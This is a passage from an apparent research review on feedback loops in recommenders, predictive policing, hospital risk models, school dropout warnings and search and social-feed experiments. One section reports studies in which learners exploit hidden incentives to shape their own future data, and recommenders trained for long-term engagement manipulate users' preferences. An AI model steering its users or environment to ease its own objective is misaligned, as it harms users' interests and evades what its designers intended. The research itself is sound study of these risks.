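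### Users whose tastes change

In the simulations so far, recommendations change what users choose but not what they like. Fybish and Susnjak list the individual feedback loop as a separate kind, in which a decision changes a person, who then supplies the next training data.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises by a fixed step after a click and falls by the same step when the system shows the item and the user does not click. Interest also determines the chance of a click, which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. With a step of 0.01, an interest of 1 grows by an average of 0.0046 each time the system shows the item, and an interest of 3 grows by 0.009. A negative interest falls in the same way.

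The researchers proved that, under fairly mild conditions of this sort, interest in an item moves towards plus or minus infinity if the system keeps showing it. They call this degeneracy. A recommender can then affect only how fast this happens, unless it eventually stops showing the item.

In a simulation with 100 items, the system showed a user five items in each of 5,000 rounds. All the recommenders except a random one quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster degeneracy than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to the accurate recommender sped up degeneracy, because it led the recommender to find items whose appeal could grow faster, but adding more noise slowed degeneracy down.

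Adding new items at a constant rate helped more. It prevented runaway changes in interests under the random recommender and the two that learned from clicks, but not under the accurate recommender or another that had advance information about which interests would grow fastest.

All of this depends on the sign of the step. Jiang and colleagues drew the steps at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half of the items, a click reduces the user's interest, as when somebody tires of a song. That interest then returns towards zero. They write that interest in every item diverges, but their theorem does not cover these items. An appendix also describes users whose interests settle. Each showing multiplies the distance between their interest and a resting point by a fixed factor, and interest converges if that factor is between −1 and 1. The model shows what would happen to users who become more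 interested with each click but gives no evidence of how many such users there are.

### Training methods that exploit influence on users

A recommender that changes people's tastes may make them easier to predict and so lower its own error. Ordinary retraining does not search for such gains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods do. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, meaning the learner starts to act on it, even if the performance measure stays the same.

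In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner fails if it makes a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

The other test is a game that the learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The learner's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Here too, a learner fails if it accepts a lower reward now for a gain that comes only from changing its future situation.

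| Training method | Did learners exploit their influence? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training by gradient steps | Almost never |
| Population-based training | Often, especially with large populations |
| An outer loop that maximises reward summed over several rounds | Yes, but not if it covered only one round |
| Q-learning, without an outer loop | In three of five runs |

Population-based training runs many copies of a learner side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. If one copy happens to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, its next task is easier, so it scores well and the procedure copies it. Selecting learners by their later results is enough to spread this behavior, even if no learner plans ahead or represents its effect on the world.

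Q-learning failed for a different reason. It estimates the average reward of each action and usually repeats its last action. Its estimate for cooperating therefore tends to come from rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher anyway, so the estimate is too high.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves the learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit instead. With context swapping, learners in both tests behaved much like those in ordinary training, although ten learners with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

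The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a story increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top story become less likely to return. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The extra changes in interests and readership appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, and context swapping did not work well against them.

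The simulated readers are built to change under any recommender, so the simulation is not evidence of how easily real readers change. It shows how results differ between training methods when the readers are the same. By the same logic, a company that tests several recommenders for months and keeps the one with the best metrics could select for influence on users, even if each recommender only learns to predict the next click.

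### Estimating and penalising changes in preference

An engineer who wants to avoid changing users' preferences has to predict those changes before deploying a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders. The network estimates how preferences change and can simulate how they would develop under a new recommender.

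The estimates were checked on 10,000 short simulated histories, because the true preferences of simulated users are known. These users gradually adopt preferences that the available content can satisfy more easily. The simulation also makes users choose more predictably in some regions of the space of possible preferences. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender could benefit from moving users to those regions.

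They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the long term. They then measured how valuable the chosen items would have been to the same users with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The penalised versions of the recommenders had to do well on all three measures together:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
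|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning for the long term raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-term recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

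This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers judged the penalised recommenders by the measures they had trained them on. They also say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users under long-term training would lead to actual manipulation. The more useful test is whether the learned model of users could replace knowledge of their true preferences. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's score. For a long-term recommender trained on simulated users without a penalty, the true total of the three measures was 3.36, while the model's estimate was 7.17. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15, much closer to the true total of 15.52.

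The penalty also requires deciding which changes are acceptable. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, and a user who discovers jazz through good suggestions would count as deviating from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past choices. It uses these simulated users to compare traditional recommenders with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word. It measures both the variety of items that users see and whether the generative recommender comes to rely on fewer of its codes.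 It also describes an earlier simulator, SimTok, which was used to identify demographic factors behind homogenisation on a simulated short-video platform.

*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that users simulated with language models avoid a problem with real platform data, which reflect the recommender that was running when the platform collected them. A language model can generate new data as it responds to a recommender. But *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) says that two early simulators of this kind, RecAgent and Agent4Rec, treat filter bubbles in limited depth.

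A simulation that uses a language model as the user still depends on assumptions about how users behave. The model's training and prompt determine whether the simulated user gets bored after the tenth cooking video, and both are harder to inspect than the sign of an update term in an equation. An agent that clicks like a person for one session may still lose interest in a topic much faster or much more slowly than a person would over a year.

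## Field evidence from police, hospitals and schools

A feedback loop exists outside a simulation only if a prediction changes what officers, doctors or teachers do, their actions change the outcomes or the records, and those records change the next model. Most field studies cover only one or two of these steps.

### The Los Angeles trial

The most detailed evidence on predictive policing comes from an experiment with PredPol's aftershock algorithm. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) covers 510 days of patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked boxes on a map where they predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither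 the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds.

The software refitted the algorithm at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of crime reports. These included crimes reported after earlier patrols, so the trial contained a complete feedback loop.

Mohler and colleagues' main result was a 7.4% reduction in crime, which they estimated by comparing the number of crimes each day with the time officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14% for the reduction. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated reduction was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

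The trial randomized which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They probably had less spare time for these patrols on days with more crime. More patrol time could then coincide with less crime even if patrols prevented nothing. Comparing crime on algorithm days and analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference. Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage for the algorithm, and Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the trial was not precise enough to show one.

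Five of the seven researchers had ties to PredPol, two as founders and three as advisers. A trial by RAND, an American research organisation, had less favourable results. Three police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a predictive method in 2012 while three others carried on as before, according to The Journalist's Resource. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that the trial found no meaningful drop in property crime, but a trial with only six districts can easily miss a small effect.

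### Signs of feedback in the trial

The Los Angeles trial also measured how the algorithm's accuracy changed when officers acted on its predictions. In Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% on days when they had the algorithm's. If patrols had mainly added crimes to the records, as in the urn model, this share should have risen. The fall is consistent with deterrence, which would make the predictions slightly self-negating, but it amounts to only about eight crimes and could easily be chance.

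The algorithm kept sending officers back to the same places, which is one ingredient of a runaway loop. On average, 97% of its boxes in Southwest were the same the next day and 62% were the same after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. Repetition alone is not evidence of feedback, because an accurate algorithm would also keep choosing the same boxes if crime there stayed high.

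The trial could hardly have detected runaway feedback, even if the feedback had begun. It lasted about eight months in Southwest, while the algorithm learned from a full year of data. Even by the end, only about a third of the training data came from days when officers had followed the algorithm. The analysts also used the same crime records, so any distortion caused by patrols could have affected both maps and partly cancelled out in the comparison.

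Mohler and colleagues state that their model does not account for police intervention. They suggest that future versions include patrol times and locations to "close the feedback loop between officers, criminals, and the algorithms".

### Arrests inside the boxes

Patrols should have a larger effect on records that officers create themselves, such as arrests. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days in the same trial. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were also unchanged in Foothill and North Hollywood, and slightly lower on algorithm days in Southwest.

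Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime were similar under both maps in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is reassuring about the algorithm compared with the analysts, but not about policing as a whole. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the comparison would not reveal whether officers arrested Black or Latino residents too often under both maps. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

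The extra arrests did not feed back into the algorithm, because it learned only from reported burglaries and vehicle crimes. If it had learned from arrests, it would have received about twice as many new records from its own boxes as from the analyst's. The urn model depends on this kind of selective observation, but the trial can't show whether the effect would have been strong enough to cause a runaway loop. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as data.

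### Audits of PredPol in use

Many police forces later bought the software. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the technology site Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol sent to police between 2018 and 2021. The journalists found them on an unsecured server.

Journalists at The Markup (2021) compared the predictions for 38 places with census data on small residential areas. In 20 of the places, most White residents lived in areas that received fewer predictions than the local median, or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven.

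A runaway loop could produce such a pattern, but so could real differences in crime or in how often victims report it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2012 federal survey report in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than White and better-off victims. Attributing the pattern to feedback would require evidence that the gap widened because officers had followed earlier predictions.

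It is unclear whether officers followed the software's predictions. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that, in arrest records from eleven departments, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. When the journalists asked, none of the departments could name an arrest that had resulted directly from a prediction.

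Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, provided enough data on patrols for a closer study. Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for the city, and officers visited the predicted area during the predicted period in 129 cases. Police officials said these visits were coincidences because the department never used the software to direct patrols. The predictions had little or no influence on policing, so there was no feedback loop to observe.

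This made Plainfield useful for testing accuracy, since patrols could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes. Of the 23,631 predictions without a visit, less than 0.5% matched a reported crime. That figure makes the software look worse than it was, because the city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types. Even if each had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a more informative measure.

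The Markup also considered whether patrols might have increased the number of recorded crimes. Officers visited 44 boxes with predictions of robbery or assault and 37 with predictions of burglary, and none had a matching crime report. But at the success rates found in the other boxes, only about 0.3 crimes would be expected across all 81, so the absence of reports is not evidence for or against feedback.

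### Why police stopped using it

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department dropped the software because it had barely used it. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department raised concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime. Elgin also stopped using it, and its deputy chief described the predictions as "policing bias-by-proxy" in Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*.

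The company, by then called Geolitica, was already selling cheaper packages without crime predictions, which let departments map their patrols and choose their own target areas. It was due to shut down at the end of 2023, though it did not announce this on its website. SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol management product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had acquired another predictive policing company, HunchLab, in 2018, so Geolitica's closure did not remove such software from the market.

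These police studies found some elements of runaway feedback: repeated patrols of the same boxes, more arrests inside them and unequal targeting of neighbourhoods. None showed the full loop in a live system, in which new records from patrols make later predictions more extreme. Departments' reasons for giving up the software suggest that many loops may have been weak because officers ignored the predictions.

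### Hospital warnings that work and look wrong

A hospital warning can have a more direct effect, because it concerns one patient and may lead to treatment within minutes. If the treatment works, the prediction looks wrong, as with the readmission model. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk and treatment halves it, only 15% of them have the event. The model then seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although 30% would have had the event without treatment.

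Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explain in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. Refitting may not help, because the new version can rate successfully treated patients as low-risk.

If doctors trust a model's false alarm and record the diagnosis, the next model trained on those records will treat it as a true case. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam and colleagues (2020) warn that feedback between a model and its future data can make the model worse when engineers update it.

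In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how large the damage might be. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on a model's warnings. They varied how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked.

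The researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths both before and after retraining. A single retraining lowered its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly gave no warning, by between 9% and 39%. So doctors would have received more false alarms for the same number of correctly predicted deaths. The mortality model's specificity was also 8% to 15% lower when the hospital built it after introducing a model for kidney injury.

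The study used data from real patients but simulated the doctors' responses and the effects of treatment. Its results varied widely with the assumptions made about those two things, which are hard to check in advance. If a hospital's doctors usually ignored the warnings, as Plainfield's officers ignored their boxes, retraining would pose little risk, but the hospital would also gain little from the model.

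### Accurate models that harm patients

Self-fulfilling predictions, such as mortality estimates that lead doctors to withdraw treatment, pose the opposite problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) analyse it mathematically in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. They consider a model's discrimination, or how well it separates patients who will have a bad outcome from those who won't.

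Suppose patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner but also benefit most from radiotherapy. A model correctly predicts that they will die early, so doctors spare them radiotherapy because it seems futile. The patients then die even sooner, and the model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates them from other patients, stays the same or improves. An engineer who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working.

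Monitoring calibration has a different weakness, because a model that helps patients should often become less well calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts, so it has been useless for treatment decisions. In the earlier example, a model that predicted a 30% risk could remain calibrated only if 30% of the patients still had the event. A model that harms patients by prompting the wrong treatment should often lose calibration too, and an outdated model can as well, so a drop in calibration alone doesn't show whether a model is helping.

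These four works show how retraining can go wrong in a hospital, but none follows a live clinical model through successive retrainings. They therefore don't establish how often the problem occurs in practice or how large it is.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was a regularly retrained model that predicted each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it ran from 2012 to 2023. The state labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk and advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first, but schools decided what help to offer.

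In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who had received predictions in eighth grade, at around age 13, and who had later graduation records. The system ranked pupils fairly well. Almost 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

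These differences do not show whether the labels helped. To find out, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Pupils received the high-risk label if their score plus a small margin of error was below 0.785. Pupils with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 should be much alike except for the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence that the label had an effect.

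The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of this cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For the change from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both intervals include zero.

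The main estimate also depends on how close to the cutoff pupils have to be. The estimated effect fell to 2.4 points when the researchers widened the range from 0.01 to 0.02 on either side, and rose to 5.7 points when they narrowed it to 0.005, but all the intervals included zero.

In a second test, the researchers looked for effects that the labels alone might miss, such as teachers reacting to the exact score. They trained one model to predict graduation from pupils' features and another from the same features plus the system's earlier predictions. If the predictions had influenced graduation, the second model might have done better, but its accuracy was almost identical. However, the predictions were calculated from the same features, so the test could separate the two only through small differences between each year's model. These may not have been large enough.

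Experiments elsewhere also found modest effects. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, in which roughly half of the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Why the scores were too low

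Wisconsin's scores consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Around 80% of White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated, as did around 80% of other pupils with a score of about 0.6. A successful warning system would be expected to produce such underestimates, because schools would help the pupils it flagged, but the underestimates alone don't show that this happened in Wisconsin.

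The estimated effect of the labels is far too small to explain this. The gap for White pupils with a score of 0.35 is 45 percentage points, while the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect of the high-risk label is 11.6 points. Pupils with very low scores may have received more help than those near the cutoff, but that help would have had to be several times as effective to explain the gap. Most of the error therefore probably came from the model. Without an estimate of the intervention's effect, an engineer could have concluded that the programme was successful when the model was badly calibrated.

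Wisconsin trained a new model for each grade every year, so in principle the effects of earlier warnings could enter later models. But graduation records take years to arrive, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available predictions date from 2013–14, so three of those five year groups had received them. On this schedule, the first model whose training data included such pupils appeared in 2018–19. The graduation records of the pupils it scored would have become training data only in 2023–24, after the system had ended, so the state did not complete a second cycle of feedback in about a decade of annual retraining.

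*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded which pupils received help in response to the scores, so the annual models also lacked this data. If the programme had worked well, this gap could have misled a retrained model in the same way as missing records of follow-up care in a hospital.

### Abrupt influence and strong influence

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a later theoretical paper, calls the early theorems' limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice" and cites the Wisconsin study as its example from education. Its argument is based on jumps in outcomes at a cutoff, which the original convergence theorem does not allow.

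A jump can be abrupt but small. In Wisconsin, about 11% of pupils received the high-risk label each year. If the label raised each of these pupils' chances of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the state's graduation rate would rise by about half a point. An effect of 11.6 points would raise it by only 1.3. The study's results are also consistent with no jump, so they can't establish that the theorem's assumption is false.

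A jump in outcomes for individual pupils at the cutoff does not necessarily produce a jump in the data as a whole. If a new model lowered every Wisconsin score by 0.01, about 940 of the pupils in the study would move from moderate to high risk. If that move raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, about 45 more of them would graduate. Because scores near the cutoff were spread roughly evenly, a change half as large would affect about half as many pupils. The theorem allows this kind of gradual response.

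The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the feedback's strength. Each one-point fall in the scores produces 45 extra graduates among 215,000 pupils, which raises the graduation rate by about 0.02 percentage points. The feedback coefficient b is therefore about −0.02, compared with 0.4 in the lending example. With feedback this weak, retraining would settle almost immediately. The estimate covers only the effect of the high-risk label and is at least as uncertain as that effect, but the feedback would have to be about 50 times stronger before retraining was at risk of diverging.

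The claim that influence is often abrupt may still be right, since doctors and schools use cutoffs. But the Wisconsin evidence does not support the idea that the resulting feedback is strong.

### Comparing the three fields

The largest measured difference in these studies is the doubling of arrests inside PredPol's boxes, but arrests are records that the police create themselves. The estimated effects on the outcomes that the models were meant to predict are much smaller. The estimate for crime in Los Angeles is 7.4%, though the comparison between the two maps offers little support for it. The estimate for graduation in Wisconsin is 4.8 percentage points, but zero remains plausible. In Plainfield, the predictions had almost no influence because the police did not use them. The works on hospitals discussed here make a convincing case that the effect could be large, but their estimates of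 its size on retraining depend on assumed responses.

The differences make sense given what each prediction can change. A patrol can easily add to the arrests in a small area, whereas a warning label is only one of many things that affect whether a teenager finishes school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that information about schools and districts alone identified high-risk pupils almost as well as individual data. The 11% of pupils ranked most at risk by a model using only this information had a graduation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for those ranked by a model that also used individual features. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. School and district conditions change slowly and depend little on the warning system, so they give a retrained model the kind of stable signal that Hardt describes.

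Hospitals may well have stronger feedback, because an effective treatment can greatly reduce a patient's risk within days and the records are soon ready for retraining. The same cycle took at least five years in Wisconsin. A field study covering several cycles would therefore be easier in a hospital than in a school, provided the hospital recorded which warnings its doctors saw and which treatments they gave in response.

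## Experiments on search engines and social feeds

Online platforms are easier to experiment on than hospitals or schools because users respond to a new ranking within seconds. A ranking can affect what people click, what they think, and what the next model learns from their clicks. In the experiments below, researchers chose the rankings and measured clicks or attitudes. They did not retrain a model on the results, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about what the next model would learn.

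### Performative power

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of a platform's influence in *Performative Power*. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that the platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over all participants u in the population U, and F is the set of models or rankings that the platform could deploy. A participant's data are z(u) under the current model and would be z_f(u) under model f. The function dist, which the investigator chooses, measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, and E denotes the expected value over chance.

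Suppose a video site has only two alternatives to its current ranking. One would change the time each viewer spends on political videos by 4 minutes a week, and the other would change it by 10. The site's performative power over that time is 10 minutes, the larger of the two changes. It would still be 10 if half the viewers watched 10 minutes more and the other half 10 minutes less, because the formula uses only the size of each change.

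The sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem is a rate per unit change in the model's parameters, while performative power is the total movement that the platform's available options allow. It also limits what a platform can gain by steering. In the notation used earlier, *Performative Power* proves that

PR(model fitted to past data) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4L_zP

where L_z again limits how much the loss can change when the data move. Each available model produces data at most P away from the current data, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart. On the past data, the fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one. Deploying the fitted model can raise its loss by at most 2L_zP, and deploying the optimal one can lower its loss by at most the same amount. A platform with little performative power therefore loses little by ignoring its own influence when it trains a model.

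Competition can reduce this power. In a simple market model from the same paper, two firms that offer perfect substitutes end up with no such power. In another, firms share the users equally and each accounts for its own influence. As the number of firms grows, their models approach a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would choose the performatively optimal model, as a monopoly would.

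An outsider can estimate performative power without seeing the platform's code. The formula takes a maximum over the platform's options, so the measured effect of any one option gives a lower bound. If researchers randomly assign searches or users to two rankings, differences in taste, habit and trust should balance out between the groups, and the remaining difference in behaviour comes from the ranking. Researchers don't need to know what the platform is trying to maximise or who its competitors are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that investigators can use the measure to ask what a platform could do or to estimate the effect of something it did.

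Existing data are sometimes enough to estimate a search engine's power over clicks on advertisements. *Performative Power* uses a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared search advertisements on either side of the score cutoff between the top slot and the one below. Moving up to the top slot added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase on the lower slot's rate of about 0.023. This increase is a lower bound on the search engine's power if the advertisements shown to one person do not affect another person's clicks.

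### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and had displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in 2024. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how many clicks such changes can redirect.

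The researchers built a Chrome extension that rearranged the results of people's everyday searches. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid some items, and revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The extension never added anything to the page, and it kept the same arrangement if somebody repeated a search.

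One arrangement left Google's page unchanged, and three others swapped two of the top three results. The rest hid the shopping box, hid the box and the ads at the top, or hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, the researchers tested only the swap of the first two results.

The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, who made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, in case knowing about the study changed their behavior, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

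| Change on Google | Result that lost clicks | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third results | First | 63% |
| Swap second and third results | Second | 39% |
| Add shopping box | First | 23% |
| Add box and advertisements | First | 44% |
| Add box, swap first and second | First | 53% |
| Add box and advertisements, swap first and second | First | 66% |

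In the first row, the top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The 63% in the second row is calculated from a fall of 27 percentage points. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box. These searches made up 3.2% of the data, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over seven arrangements, so the estimates in those rows are much less precise than those for the simple swaps.

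The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally, not a representative sample. The Commission's decision gives a similar figure for a two-place drop in the British market, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to this group.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply these percentages to a hypothetical rival website. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If small changes to the results page can remove about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

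The experiment also assumes that rearranging one search does not affect how people treat the next, which is plausible for occasional small changes. But if a search engine kept putting worse results on top, users might stop trusting the top result or switch to a competitor, and the redirected share could shrink. The Commission's investigation included an earlier experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results.

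### From clicks to the next ranking

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable, at least for a search engine that does not personalise its results. If the engine had started with the top two results in the wrong order and ranked them by clicks alone, the click data would not have led it to correct the order.

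Google's top result received 1.8 times as many clicks when it was shown first as when it was shown second. If other results gain as much from being first, a result in second place has to be 1.8 times as attractive as the one above it to get as many clicks. If it were better by less than that, it would still rank second by raw clicks.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues used a similar position effect, dividing an item's value by 1.7 in second place and by 2.4 in third. On Google, moving the top result to second place divided its clicks by 1.8, and moving it to third divided them by 2.7. Values and clicks are different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the simulation did not greatly exaggerate the effect of the top positions.

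Hardt cites the search experiment as evidence that a model's influence in real settings is "a first-order term", too large for theorists to treat as a small error. However, Google's preferred result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there, so an engineer could still recover some information about quality by comparing clicks on results in the same position.

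Search engineers have methods for removing position bias from click data, including showing some results in random order. A loop that ranks by raw clicks is therefore closer to a worst case than to how Google works. The experiment showed that position has a large effect on the data, but it did not measure how much of that effect remains in the next model after such corrections.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

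People can click on a different search result without changing their minds. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election to test whether feeds change political attitudes. The academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American users saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups with similar political leanings, and 14.7% from those with opposing ones. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Posts classified as political made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

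The experiment included 23,377 users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of the treatment group. It used the strongest setting that would not leave some people with almost empty feeds. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from opposing sources increased only modestly, and posts from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposing increased more. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation.

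The researchers had chosen eight measures of attitudes in advance, including hostility between supporters of the two parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They found no measurable effect on any of them and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a 100-point scale where answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.12 standard deviations would be 3 points.

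In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but they also saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

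The newest-first feed changed several things at once, and some of the changes could have offset each other. For example, less hostile language might have reduced polarisation while more untrustworthy content increased it. The experiment tested the overall effect of replacing the algorithm, so it cannot rule out opposite effects from individual changes.

Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts. It did not change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, one of the researchers.

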